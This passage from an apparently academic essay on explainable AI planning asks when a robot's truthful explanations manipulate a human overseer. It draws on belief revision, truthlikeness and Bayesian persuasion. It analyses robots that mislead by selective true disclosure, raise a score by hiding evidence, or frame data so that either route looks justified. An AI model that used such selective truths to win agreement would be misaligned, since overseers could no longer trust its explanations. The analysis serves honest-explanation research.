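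The designers can still cheat by putting a falsehood into R. If they add that the east route is blocked further on, then south is optimal in R and the three-edit explanation from version A is monotonic. The proof applies only to R, so it can't show whether R describes the building accurately.

### Safe belief

Logicians have studied a similar kind of stability that does refer to the actual world. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, define *safe belief* as a true belief that is stable under new true information. The notion, which *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief* (2015) traces back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, uses the same ranking of possible worlds as belief revision. Demey (2018), in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, sets it beside two more familiar attitudes:

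- A person *knows* p if p is true in every world they haven't ruled out.
- A person *believes* p if p is true in the most plausible of those worlds.
- A person *safely believes* p if p is true in every one of those worlds that is at least as plausible as the actual one.

It isn't obvious that the last definition has anything to do with new information, but the connection is short. True information never rules out the actual world. After any true announcement, the most plausible worlds left are therefore at least as plausible as the actual one, and if p is true in all of those, the person goes on believing p. Conversely, suppose p is false in some world v that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Somebody could then truthfully announce that the actual world is one of those two. Since v is at least as plausible as the other, the person would no longer believe p. (Van Benthem and Smets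 add that stability holds for factual statements, whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes. "South is the cheapest open route" is a statement of this kind.)

They also give an example, under the heading "Misleading with the truth", of a true belief that isn't safe. A person considers three worlds possible. The proposition p is true in the most plausible world, false in the next, and true in the least plausible, which is the actual world. The person correctly believes p, but for the wrong reason. When they learn that the most plausible world isn't the actual one, they fall back on the next and wrongly conclude that p is false.

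The same thing can happen in version A. After the minimal explanation, the person correctly believes that south is the best route. The actual building differs in two ways from the one they now picture, because of the collapsed wall and the blockage beyond it. A building with only the collapsed wall differs in one way, so they find it more plausible than the actual building, and in that building east is best. Their belief about the route is therefore true but not safe. After the three-edit explanation, south is best in every world they haven't ruled out, so in the logician's sense they know it. In version B, the belief is false, and a false belief is never safe because the actual world is one of the worlds to check.

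This connects monotonic explanation to the old philosophical question of what knowledge requires beyond true belief. One answer, associated with Keith Lehrer, is that no further truth should be able to defeat the belief. Baltag and Smets (2016), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, describe safe belief as capturing a version of Lehrer's "indefeasible knowledge". If they are right, an agent that aims for monotonic explanations is trying to give people something close to knowledge that the plan is best, whereas completeness requires only that people believe it.

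How close safe belief comes to guaranteeing monotonicity depends on R. The guarantee holds if R is accurate and the person considers a world less plausible the more it changes their floor plan. Any model they could pass through between H + E and R changes the floor plan no more than R does, so it is at least as plausible as the actual world. If they safely believe that the plan is best, it must be best in all of these models, so the explanation is monotonic.

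The reverse fails, because new information doesn't have to come as an edit. Suppose the south route could have been blocked too, although it isn't. After the robot gives the three-edit explanation, someone tells the person that either the wall has collapsed or the south route is blocked. This is true, since the wall has collapsed. But each possibility is a single change to what the person believes, so they have no reason to favor either and are no longer sure that the south route is open. The explanation is still monotonic, because no edit can express an either-or statement.

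That example is contrived, and the more serious gap appears when R is wrong. If the robot has mistaken dust for rubble, its explanation can be monotonic with respect to R, and the person will still stop agreeing on learning that north is clear. Safe belief requires the agreement to survive that truth too, while monotonicity only requires it to survive the rest of R. But an agent can't directly aim for safe belief, because it can't check its explanation against truths it doesn't have.

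The person can't do the checking either. Van Benthem and Smets show that someone may lack a safe belief without being able to realize it, because a belief's safety depends partly on what would come up later in the inquiry. To the person in version A, agreeing feels the same after two edits as after three.

### Is the shorter explanation harmless?

The obvious objection to monotonicity is that it rules out the two-edit explanation in version A, which harmed nobody. South is the best route, and the only truth that would undo the person's agreement is the fact about the wall. Learning that fact alone would mislead them, moving them from a right conclusion to a wrong one.

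A defender can accept all of this and still want the third edit. The person in version A is right for the wrong reason, and the robot knows it. More importantly, the two-edit explanation is word for word what the robot gives in version B. If people accept that explanation when it is harmless, they have no ground for refusing it when it is harmful. The third edit is valuable because the robot in version B can't truthfully provide it.

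The remark may sound odd to someone who thinks the wall is standing, because they would have no reason to care about a blockage behind it. They might even guess from the remark that the wall has gone, but this would not undo their agreement, which no longer depends on the wall.

Monotonic explanations seem to be only modestly longer than minimal ones. Chakraborti and colleagues computed both for twelve test problems, and the monotonic explanation was no longer in eight of them, including every planetary-rover and logistics problem. In the four block-stacking problems, it needed one to three extra edits, out of ten differences in total. But these problems are small, and a commander dealing with a large damaged building might have to hear much more.

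Computing time varied more. In the rover domain, finding a monotonic explanation took over half an hour, and for one problem over an hour, while finding a minimal one took less than two minutes. In the logistics domain, the monotonic search was faster, taking 9 to 14 seconds while the minimal search took more than a minute. The agent could leave out almost nothing in that domain, so the backward search ended early, as in version A.

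A compromise would be to guard only against truths that the person is likely to learn. Sreedharan and colleagues consider an agent that is unsure what a person believes. They define the *robustness* of an explanation as the total probability of the candidate models in which it is complete. One could apply the same measure to what the person may learn later. If there is a 10 percent chance that they hear about the wall without hearing about a blockage behind it, the two-edit explanation in version A has a robustness of 0.9.

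But if the person in version B has a 10 percent chance of hearing about the wall, the explanation there also scores 0.9. When the agent has no good reason to offer, robustness measures its chance of not getting caught, and the agent could raise its score by making the wall harder to see. The condition separates the two versions only when it covers all the truths in R, including those the person will probably never hear. An agent that needs to be brief can use probabilities to decide which facts to mention first, but they are a poor guide to whether it is being honest.

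### When the agent misjudges the person

The definition also depends on H, which the agent can only estimate. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) raises the problem that people may update their beliefs without the robot knowing, and proposes that the person and robot use dialogue to find out where they differ. If the agent's estimate of H is wrong, an explanation that is monotonic under that estimate may not even produce agreement.

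A monotonic explanation still works when the person knows more of the truth than the robot thinks, whereas a minimal one can fail. Suppose the person has already seen the collapsed wall on a camera, but the robot doesn't know this. The minimal explanation fails because the person can see a way east. The three-edit explanation works because it makes no difference whether the person learns about the wall before or after the explanation. In general, if the person's real model is H plus some true edits F, then after hearing E they have H + E + F, which the definition already covers. A monotonic explanation is therefore one that is complete for everyone whose model lies between H and R.

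This also makes monotonicity easier to check than the definition suggests. With ten unmentioned facts, the definition covers 1,024 sets of further edits. Sreedharan and colleagues use a shortcut for explaining a plan to a person whose model is uncertain, and it works here too. It tests the plan in the easiest and hardest models the person could end up with. In the easiest, they learn every unmentioned fact that helps and none that hinders, and in the hardest, they learn the reverse. If the plan is optimal in the easiest model and still works in the hardest, it is optimal in every model in between, provided that its cost is the same in all of them and each fact only helps or only hinders. An inspector with access to H and R would therefore have to solve one planning problem and simulate one plan. The two-edit explanation in version A fails in the easiest model, where the wall is down and nothing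 lies behind it. Fetch's minimal explanation fails in the hardest, where driving requires a lowered torso and tucking doesn't lower it.

D can leave in place false beliefs that the agent doesn't know about. If the person thinks that a service tunnel crosses the building at a cost of 3, and H doesn't include the tunnel, then nothing in D corrects the mistake. The person will hear all three statements and still ask why the robot isn't using the tunnel, but the question at least lets the robot add the tunnel to H and answer.

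Even with a perfect H, monotonicity protects only the person's agreement about the plan under discussion. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that someone who has heard a shortened explanation will base later decisions on a model that is only partly true. For example, from the 2017 paper's monotonic explanation for Fetch, the person learns that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. They accept the plan, and no further fact about Fetch will change that. But they still don't know that Fetch has to tuck its arm, and in their model it could have lowered its torso directly at the same cost. If they later drive Fetch themselves, they may lower the torso directly, leave the arm out and tip the robot over.

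## The view that the listener's beliefs must move towards the truth

The person who tips Fetch over had a lasting reason to accept its plan but still misunderstood the robot. Anyone who finds this unsatisfactory may prefer to judge an explanation by whether the listener's beliefs, taken as a whole, end up closer to the truth than they began.

This view sensibly gives credit for partial improvement, since a listener who had four false beliefs and now has two has gained something. But it is hard to compare two sets of beliefs that are both partly false. Karl Popper wanted to say that science makes progress even if all its theories are false, so in 1963 he proposed a definition of when one false theory is closer to the truth than another. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed that, under this definition, no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another.

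### Measuring the distance

Philosophers have since developed other measures of *truthlikeness*, meaning how close a possibly false body of beliefs is to the whole truth. In *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, Niiniluoto starts from complete descriptions, which settle every fact. The distance between two of them is the fraction of facts on which they differ. Here d(w) is the distance between a description w and the true one.

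Most people's beliefs leave several descriptions open. For a body of beliefs T, Niiniluoto adds up two quantities:

distance of T = a · (smallest d(w) in T) + b · (sum of d(w) over T) / (sum of d(w) over all descriptions)

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. The first part is small if T leaves open at least one description near the truth. The second part grows with each description far from the truth that T leaves open. Without the second part, someone who believed nothing would get a perfect score, because they haven't ruled out the truth.

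Niiniluoto's example dates from when there were nine planets. Someone believes that there are 10 or 20 planets. They then learn the true statement that there are 9 or 20. Only 20 fits both, so they conclude that there are 20. The message was true and their reasoning was faultless, but they are now much further from the right answer.

Suppose that the possible answers run from 0 to 20, that d is the difference from 9, divided by 11, and that a and b are both ½. The person, who was nearly right, starts at a distance of about 0.10 and ends at 0.55, so the true message harms them. The same message helps someone with no idea how many planets there are, who goes from 0.50 to 0.05.

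In Niiniluoto's other version, someone believes that there are 19 planets and learns that there are 9 or 20. They now have to give up their belief, and under the principle of minimal change they move to the nearest possibility, which is 20.

(Pluto has since lost its status, which leaves eight planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a neat point with this: "there are 9 planets" is now false, but it is arguably closer to the whole truth than its true negation, that the number is less than or greater than 9.)

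### When a true message does help

Niiniluoto also shows that if everything a person believes is true and they learn another truth, they never end up further from the truth. True beliefs leave the true description open, so the first part of the formula is zero. It stays zero because a true message can't exclude the true description. The message can only remove other descriptions, so the second part can't grow.

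This rarely applies in model reconciliation, because a listener who needs an explanation almost always has false beliefs, such as that the wall is still standing.

Cevolani and Calandra reach a more positive result for simpler beliefs. They consider a person whose beliefs form a plain list of claims, such as "the door works" and "north is clear", without any either-or statements. Each true claim adds t/n to the person's score for closeness to the truth and each false one subtracts (1 − t)/n, where n is the number of facts and t is positive and at most ½. A false claim therefore lowers the score at least as much as a true one raises it. On learning a new list, the person replaces the claims it contradicts, adds any new ones and keeps the rest. Cevolani and Calandra prove that a true list always brings the person closer to the truth, unless they already believe all of it. An entirely false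 list takes them further away.

A partly false message moves the listener's beliefs towards the truth only if its gains outweigh its losses. In one of their examples, a listener is wrong about three facts out of six, right about two and undecided about the last. The listener accepts a message that corrects all three errors but is wrong about the other three facts. With t at ⅓, the listener's beliefs end up slightly closer to the truth.

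The edits in model reconciliation are plain claims of this sort, so the problem with the planets can't arise. If R is accurate and the listener takes each edit literally, every permitted edit reduces the distance by 1/n. Honest agents therefore meet the view's requirement automatically, but the view, applied this way, adds nothing to the rule against false statements.

In one respect this view demands less, because if only the total number of errors matters, an agent can offset a lie with enough truths. Suppose that in version A the robot says that north and middle are blocked, that the wall has collapsed and that the left door doesn't work. It has corrected three errors and added one, so the person is wrong about two facts out of five. The honest minimal explanation also leaves them wrong about two.

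The encouraging result also depends on listeners drawing no further conclusions. Someone in version B who hears only that north is blocked might wrongly guess that the door has jammed and that the east route is blocked too, which would leave them with four errors instead of the three they started with.

### Counting errors in the building

The person with the floor plan has a complete description in mind, so Niiniluoto's measure ranks their beliefs by how many of the five facts they have wrong. In version A, they start with four errors, a distance of 4/5. After the minimal explanation, they are wrong only about the wall and the blockage behind it, so the distance falls to 2/5. If the robot says instead that the left door is blocked, they lose their one true belief and the distance rises to 5/5. The measure distinguishes the two explanations even though both get the person to agree.

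That result depends on the list of facts. Miller showed in 1974 that such counts depend on the vocabulary, using an example about whether the weather is hot, rainy and windy. In the building, we can keep fact 1 and replace each of the others with a claim that pairs it with the door, such as "north is blocked if and only if the left door works". The new list can express everything that the old one could, and in version A all five of its claims are true. The person with the floor plan still has four wrong, and the honest explanation still leaves two wrong. But someone who believes the lie about the door has only one wrong. They think that the door doesn't work and that none of the other four facts is true, so they get all four pairings right.

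Nobody would write a planning task this way. A defender of this view can reasonably insist on using the facts that the robot's actions depend on, which are about doors and corridors. But the designers choose the vocabulary for stating those facts, just as they choose the costs.

Version B is a more serious problem for this view, and it needs no tricks. The person starts with three errors, because they are right that nothing blocks the east route beyond the wall. The explanation corrects two of them, so their distance from the truth falls from 3/5 to 1/5. But their verdict on the robot's plan changes from true to false, because they correctly thought that south was not the best route and now think that it is.

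A different measure of closeness to the truth doesn't help. In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, Baltag and Smets (2011) suggest one that avoids counting facts. They measure a person's distance from the truth by the longest series of true messages that could still be news to that person. If a listener firmly trusts the source, any true message they didn't already believe brings them closer. The explanation in version B is such a message, so it counts as progress by this measure too.

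Could one give more weight to the facts that matter most? Not if the weights go to single facts. The robot's explanation corrects facts 2 and 3 and makes none of the others wrong, so a weighted count of errors can't rise, whatever the weights. The damage is to a conclusion that the person draws from several facts together. The measure therefore has to include the question at issue, which is whether the robot's plan is the best one:

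(1 − q) · (share of facts wrong) + q · (1 if the verdict on the plan is wrong, otherwise 0)

With q at ½, the results are as follows:

| Situation | Facts wrong | Verdict on going south | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, at first | 4/5 | wrong | 0.9 |
| Version A, after "north and middle are blocked" | 2/5 | right | 0.2 |
| Version A, after "the left door is blocked" | 5/5 | right | 0.5 |
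| Version B, at first | 3/5 | right | 0.3 |
| Version B, after "north and middle are blocked" | 1/5 | wrong | 0.6 |

The explanation in version B now counts as a step away from the truth, as it should. But the lie in version A now counts as an improvement on saying nothing, because it leads the person to the right verdict. Adjusting the weight q doesn't solve this, because q must exceed 2/7 for the explanation in version B to count as a step away from the truth, and the lie in version A already counts as an improvement once q exceeds 1/6. The honest explanation scores better than the lie whenever q is below 1, so the measure works better for choosing between things the robot could say than for judging whether any one of them is acceptable.

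Someone also has to choose the question on which the listener's beliefs are judged. If it were "Which route is best?", the person in version B would be wrong both before the explanation (north) and after it (south). A person who had to cross the building alone would be glad of the explanation, since without it they would have walked into rubble. But the person outside is deciding whether to accept the robot's plan, and they were better placed to decide that before the robot spoke.

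### More than one message

A defender of the view can reply that one explanation is only a start. If the agent keeps telling the truth, the listener should get there eventually, and a wrong verdict along the way is temporary. Whether this is so depends on how the listener handles a series of messages. The AGM postulates concern a single revision. For a series, one also needs a rule for how each message changes the listener's ranking of possible worlds, and there are three well-known ones:

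- *Conditioning* deletes every world in which the message is false.
- *Radical revision*, also known as lexicographic revision, deletes nothing. It ranks all the worlds in which the message is true above all those in which it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order.
- *Minimal revision* moves only the most plausible worlds in which the message is true to the top, and leaves the rest of the ranking alone.

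Baltag and Smets match these three ways of revising beliefs to degrees of trust in the source. Conditioning suits a source that can't be wrong, radical revision suits one that is very reliable but fallible, and minimal revision suits a rumor. In their example, a pollster named Charles believes a voter named Mary will vote Democrat. He finds it less plausible that she won't vote, and least plausible that she will vote Republican, but she will in fact vote Republican. Charles then hears that she won't vote Democrat.

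All three methods lead him to believe that Mary won't vote, but they give different results when he then learns that she will. If he used conditioning or radical revision, he correctly concludes that she votes Republican, because that is the only possibility left (conditioning) or the next in his ranking (radical revision). If he used minimal revision, "Democrat" has dropped only one place in his ranking, so he goes back to believing that she votes Democrat, which he had just given up.

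Suppose instead that the rumor is "either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat". This is true, because she will vote Republican. Charles currently believes that she will vote Democrat, so the rumor also fits the possibility that she doesn't vote, and he moves that to the top. When he hears the rumor again, it is still true, but because he has changed his mind, it now also fits the possibility that she votes Democrat, and he moves that back to the top. Baltag and Smets show that if he keeps hearing the rumor, he will go back and forth forever, even though every message is true and any two in a row are enough to work out that Mary will vote Republican.

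This can't happen with the other two methods, at least when there are finitely many possibilities. Baltag and Smets prove that if a listener uses conditioning or radical revision on true messages, their beliefs eventually stop changing. They see a general tension between keeping as much as possible of what one believes and getting closer to the truth, both of which seem rational.

### Learning in the limit

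A listener's beliefs may stop changing while they are still false. To find out when beliefs settle on the truth, logicians have borrowed an idea from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning languages. The listener receives an endless stream of messages. The stream is *sound* if every message in it is true, and *complete* if every true message of the kind that could arrive eventually does. A method *identifies* a world *in the limit* if, on every sound and complete stream for that world, the listener eventually believes in exactly that world and never changes their mind again. The listener needn't know that this has happened.

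Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, prove that whenever some method can learn which of a set of worlds is the actual one, conditioning and radical revision can too, given a suitable initial ranking. They use an example with three worlds to prove that this does not hold for minimal revision.

The example can be applied to the building. Suppose the listener knows that the north route, the middle route, or both are blocked, and the only possible messages are "north is blocked" and "middle is blocked". A listener who uses conditioning can learn which of the three possibilities is true if they start out thinking "both" is the least plausible. If both messages arrive, the listener rules out the other two possibilities. If only one ever arrives, the listener believes that only that route is blocked.

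Minimal revision fails whatever the initial ranking. If only north is blocked, the listener will keep hearing "north is blocked", which is also true when both routes are blocked. They can therefore get the right answer only if they rank "only north" above "both" from the start. For the same reason, they have to rank "only middle" above "both". Now suppose that both routes are blocked. "North is blocked" brings "only north" to the top, "middle is blocked" brings "only middle" to the top, and neither message ever brings "both" to the top. If the robot alternates between these two true statements, the listener alternates between "only north" and "only middle", which are both false.

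The person with the floor plan has the same problem if they revise minimally and the robot gives its two facts one at a time. After hearing that north is blocked, they expect the robot to take the middle route. When they then hear that the middle is blocked, they find it most plausible that nothing else differs from the floor plan, so they go back to expecting the robot to go north. The robot can prevent this by giving both facts in a single sentence. The problem never arises in model reconciliation, which assumes that edits accumulate.

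This is less of a handicap than one might think, according to *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025). The paper proves that minimal revision can learn any set of worlds in which each world has a finite collection of messages that are all true together only in that world. This covers every case where there are finitely many worlds and the listener can hear that something is false as well as that it is true. In the building, that would mean hearing "middle is clear" whenever the middle route is clear.

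The result depends on how the listener initially ranks the worlds. Their proof uses a listener who finds all the worlds equally plausible and waits until the messages have eliminated all but one. They report that no other initial ranking works when there are two facts, each of which a message can affirm or deny. The person with an old floor plan is therefore worse placed than someone who has never seen one, much as with the planets.

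Suppose that a stream contains a finite number of false messages, and that a later message corrects each of them. Baltag and colleagues show that a listener who uses radical revision recovers from these errors, because after the correction the ranking is exactly what it would have been without the error. But under conditioning, a listener who believes a false message deletes the actual world, and no later message can bring it back.

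With minimal revision, errors can do lasting damage even after they are corrected. An example from Baccini and colleagues can be retold with two routes, where north is blocked and the middle is clear. The listener starts with no opinion and hears "middle is blocked" (false), "north is clear" (false), "north is blocked" (true), and then "middle is clear" (true) over and over. Both errors have been corrected, but the listener never again has a view about north. Without the errors, the same listener would have learned the truth about both routes.

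Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, tested the three methods on small random problems, with about five possible worlds and a dozen possible messages, all true. Conditioning found the actual world in 94 to 98 percent of cases, radical revision in 97 to 99 percent and minimal revision in 77 to 82 percent. The first two sometimes failed because some of the random problems had no solution. They also prove that stubbornness removes the guarantee for all three methods. If a listener changes their mind only after hearing something twice, a stream containing every truth exactly once has no effect on them. The remedy is to repeat every truth endlessly, which conflicts with an agent's aim of being brief.

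### Truths that never arrive

All the positive results assume a complete stream of observations. Baltag and colleagues state in their abstract that the observations must include "only and all true data". The rule against false statements ensures that the listener gets only true data, but an agent that chooses what to say, for whatever reason, decides whether the listener gets all of it.

In version B, the robot could report only differences from the floor plan and repeat forever that north and middle are blocked. This stream is sound but incomplete, because the robot never mentions the collapsed wall, which is also a difference. In another building with the same two blockages and an intact wall, the same stream would be both sound and complete. A listener whose method can learn the truth about that other building must settle on that building's description after hearing the stream. In version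 B, a listener with such a method hears the same messages, so they settle on the same description and go on believing that the wall is standing.

Any method that can find the truth in the building with the intact wall leads the listener to a falsehood in version B. The listener isn't careless, because a long silence is good evidence if the agent eventually reports every difference.

The person will also have no warning. Baltag and Smets prove that with conditioning or radical revision, a listener who receives true answers to a series of questions will eventually be able to predict all the remaining answers in that series. If the robot chooses the questions, the person ends up right about everything the robot discusses, and sees no errors in the robot's answers or in their own predictions.

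One way to repair this is to make the robot report on every fact either way, so that it has to say whether the wall is standing or has collapsed. In version B it can't truthfully say that the wall is standing, and if it says nothing, a person who knows the list of facts can see that one is missing. But completeness requires only that each truth arrive eventually. However long the robot has kept quiet about the wall, it could still mention it tomorrow, so no finite silence breaks the promise. A usable rule would need a deadline as well as a list, and by the time the agent has worked through the list it has given the full explanation that a minimal one was supposed to replace. (A listener with a safe belief about the route has no need of any of this.)

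The person can also fill the gaps by asking questions. If the agent answered every question truthfully, it would be up to the person to make the explanation complete. But they have to think of the question. Dave asked about the collapsed wall by the swimming pool only after he had seen it.

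## The view that manipulation lies in how the statements are chosen

Before Dave saw the collapsed wall, he could learn about it only from the robot. The robot follows a rule for choosing which true things to say, and some people would judge its honesty by that rule. On this view, an agent that picks a statement for its effect on agreement is manipulating the listener, even if the statement is true and leaves the listener with fewer false beliefs.

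In version A, the rule for minimal explanations leads the robot to say that north and middle are blocked, and the person loses nothing. In version B, the designers have written their private reasons into the costs. The same rule then produces the same sentence, and the person accepts the wrong route. Someone who judges the rule would say it was already at fault in version A but happened to do no harm there.

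Economists have studied this kind of selection closely because lawyers, advertisers and lobbyists depend on it. They have worked out how much a speaker can gain from it without lying.

### A prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (whom to call, which forensic tests to run, what to ask the experts), and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

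Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. He does better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the test then incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

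0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100, twice as many as are guilty, although the prosecutor has reported every result truthfully and she has made no mistake in her reasoning.

The prosecutor can't raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. If a listener updates correctly, the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by how often she reaches each one, must equal the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this *Bayes plausibility*, and here it holds because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. They prove that it is the only limit on the beliefs a speaker can produce by designing the evidence. The prosecutor's design leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and only barely persuaded when she convicts. If she were any more confident of guilt when she convicts, he could have incriminated a few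 more innocent people and she would still have convicted.

The same reasoning gives a general method. We plot the speaker's payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the listener's starting belief is the most the speaker can achieve. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 while the judge's belief in guilt is below one half and 1 from there on, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as her belief goes from 0 to one half. At a belief of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

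The judge is no better off with the prosecutor's test, even though she learns something true about every defendant. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right in 70 cases. A perfect test would have made her right in all 100.

People disagree about whether this counts as manipulation. The judge has no false beliefs. She correctly thinks that an incriminated defendant has an even chance of being guilty, so anyone who thinks manipulation requires deception should conclude that the judge was not manipulated. But the prosecutor chose the test for its effect on the number of convictions, and on the view that the rule is what matters, a bad rule is still bad when the judge has been told about it.

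Knowing the rule does give her some protection, because a listener who knows how a speaker selects evidence, and reasons correctly about it, can't do worse on average than if she had heard nothing. She can always ignore the message. The person in the building lacks this protection because they don't know the robot's rule, and model reconciliation assumes that they add each edit to their model without wondering why the robot picked it. The robot also chooses its words after it has seen the building, whereas the prosecutor must commit to a test before he knows the result.

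### Offering a way to read the facts

A speaker can also persuade without supplying any new facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a persuader and a receiver who have the same data, and the persuader tells the receiver how to interpret it. They call such an interpretation a model, but it isn't a model of a planning task, so "reading" is a safer word here. A reading m specifies how likely the data h would be in each possible state of the world ω, written π_m(h | ω). The receiver starts with a prior belief μ₀ about the state and a default reading d. They adopt the persuader's reading if it makes the data at least as likely as their own does:

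Pr(h | m, μ₀) ≥ Pr(h | d, μ₀)

Each side is the likelihood of the data averaged over the states, weighted by the prior. After picking a reading, the receiver updates their beliefs correctly and takes the action that then seems best.

This is the closest thing in economics to model reconciliation. The person watching the screen already has the data, namely that the robot is going south. That makes no sense on the old floor plan, but after the explanation it is what one would expect from a sensible robot. Completeness is therefore a kind of fit. The false statement that the left door is blocked fits the robot's behavior as well as the truth does.

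Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the receiver can judge a reading but doesn't invent one. They compare the receiver to a comedy audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write it. This seems to describe someone with an old floor plan, who can see that two blockages would explain the southern route but would be unlikely to think of a collapsed wall.

In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose last three succeeded. All five companies actually had the same chance of success. The investor, who started with no idea what that chance was, should put it at 57 percent for the next company. The persuader says that this time is different and that only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80 percent. The investor compares the two readings and adopts the persuader's false one because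 it makes the record five times as likely (8.3 percent against 1.7 percent). A constant chance of success rarely produces a run of failures followed by a run of successes.

There is a limit to this, and it follows from Bayes' rule in two steps. If the receiver ends up with belief μ, then for every state ω

Pr(h | m, μ₀) = π_m(h | ω) · μ₀(ω) / μ(ω)

No likelihood exceeds 1, so the fit can't exceed μ₀(ω) / μ(ω) for any state. The best possible fit for a reading that leads to belief μ is therefore

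fit = 1 / (largest value of μ(ω) / μ₀(ω))

The denominator measures how far the receiver's belief has moved. The further the persuader wants to move it, the worse the reading must fit.

Suppose that Pat thinks 20 percent of managed funds are good and will invest in one if the chance that it is good reaches 50 percent. He believes that good funds have high returns three times in four and bad funds one time in four. When he sees a fund with high returns, he puts the chance that it is good at 43 percent and doesn't invest. A broker could tell him that all good funds have high returns and no bad funds do. But high returns would then occur only 20 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent on Pat's own view, so he doesn't believe the broker. The broker does better to say that all good funds and just under 19 percent of bad funds have high returns. This account also makes high returns 35 percent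 likely, but it raises the chance that the fund is good to 57 percent, so Pat invests.

The trade-off protects people whose own reading already fits the data well. It gives little protection when the data are noisy, because then even the true reading fits badly. Rival persuaders don't necessarily help either. If two of them argue for opposite conclusions and the receiver will consider any reading, the winning reading makes the data look inevitable, so the receiver keeps their original belief. A juror who hears two skilled lawyers would then give the same verdict as if there had been no evidence open to interpretation.

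The persuader doesn't need to see the data first. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, considers a politician who wants a voter to regard him as the legitimate president however the election turns out. Before the vote, he spreads two readings of the result, one that the election is fair and one that it is rigged against him. Suppose the voter gives him a 70 percent chance of being the rightful winner. On the first reading, the reported result is always correct. On the second, officials always report a defeat if he has won, and report a defeat half the time if he has lost. If they report a victory, the first reading fits better (it gives that report a probability of 0.7, against 0.15 on the second), and the voter becomes certain that he won. If they report a defeat, the second fits better (0.85 against 0.3), and her belief that he really won rises to 82 percent.

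Both results have raised her belief, which Bayes plausibility rules out for anyone who sticks to one reading. Aina shows that the persuader still faces limits, because the receiver has to adopt each reading after the result it was made for. But when there are two states and the receiver thinks them equally likely, the persuader can produce any belief after any result. A robot could do something similar by announcing in advance that it takes short routes when the building is clear and long ones when it isn't, so that either route would look like good judgment.

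### What the listener loses

Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver into two parts. Let V be how well the receiver does, judged by the true state of the world, after acting on a given reading. The average effect is

E[V(true reading) − V(default)] + E[V(persuader's reading) − V(true reading)]

The first part, the *information* component, can't be negative, because on average nobody does worse by using the true reading. The second part, the *framing* component, can't be positive if the persuader could have got the receiver to accept the true reading, because he departs from the truth only for his own benefit.

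The same division works for edits to a planning model. Let K(M) be what the person really ends up paying, at their own costs, after deciding with model M, and let T be the true model. The *framing loss* of an explanation E is

K(H + E) − K(T)

In version B, suppose that the person chooses the route. If the robot says nothing, they send it north, where it runs into rubble and has to find another way, for a total cost of 10. With the true model, they would choose east, at a cost of 5. After hearing that north and middle are blocked, they choose south, at a cost of 6. The robot's message therefore lowers the cost by 4 compared with silence. In terms of the two components, the full truth would lower it by 5, and the robot's selection raises it by 1.

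Silence would cost the same in version A, where north is also blocked. This gives the following results for both versions:

| What the person hears | Cost in version A | Framing loss in A | Cost in version B | Framing loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| "North and middle are blocked" | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| "The left door is blocked" (false) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Everything that differs from the floor plan | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

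Framing loss distinguishes the two versions, even though the robot says the same words and the person ends up with the same model in both. It also measures how badly the robot has treated the person. A robot that makes someone lose one unit out of six has treated them less badly than one that sends them into rubble.

But framing loss doesn't distinguish lies from true statements, as the third row shows. If R is accurate and contains the person's own costs, any complete explanation of an optimal plan has a framing loss of zero, whether its statements are true or false, because the person accepts the plan that is in fact best for them. A loss can arise only if R is inaccurate, if R contains somebody else's costs, or if the robot recommends a plan it knows isn't the best. The first is an honest error. A robot that mistakes dust for rubble can cause a large framing loss without manipulating anyone,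 so framing loss measures the damage but doesn't determine who is to blame for it.

The message in version B was better than silence, but Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, give an example in which a true statement leaves the listener worse off than silence would have. Player A goes left or right, and then player B picks one of two outcomes. On the left, A would get 0 or 2, and on the right, 1 or 3. A doesn't know how B chooses, so A considers the worst case and goes right, which guarantees at least 1. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2.

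Now B announces, truthfully, that if A goes left, B will pick the outcome that gives A 2. This raises the guarantee on the left from 0 to 2, above the 1 guaranteed on the right, so A goes left. A's guarantee has risen from 1 to 2, but A gets 2 instead of 3, while B gets 3 instead of 2. If B had also announced what it would do on the right, A would have gone right and received 3. The framing loss is 1, as in version B, but here the message brings A no gain to offset it.

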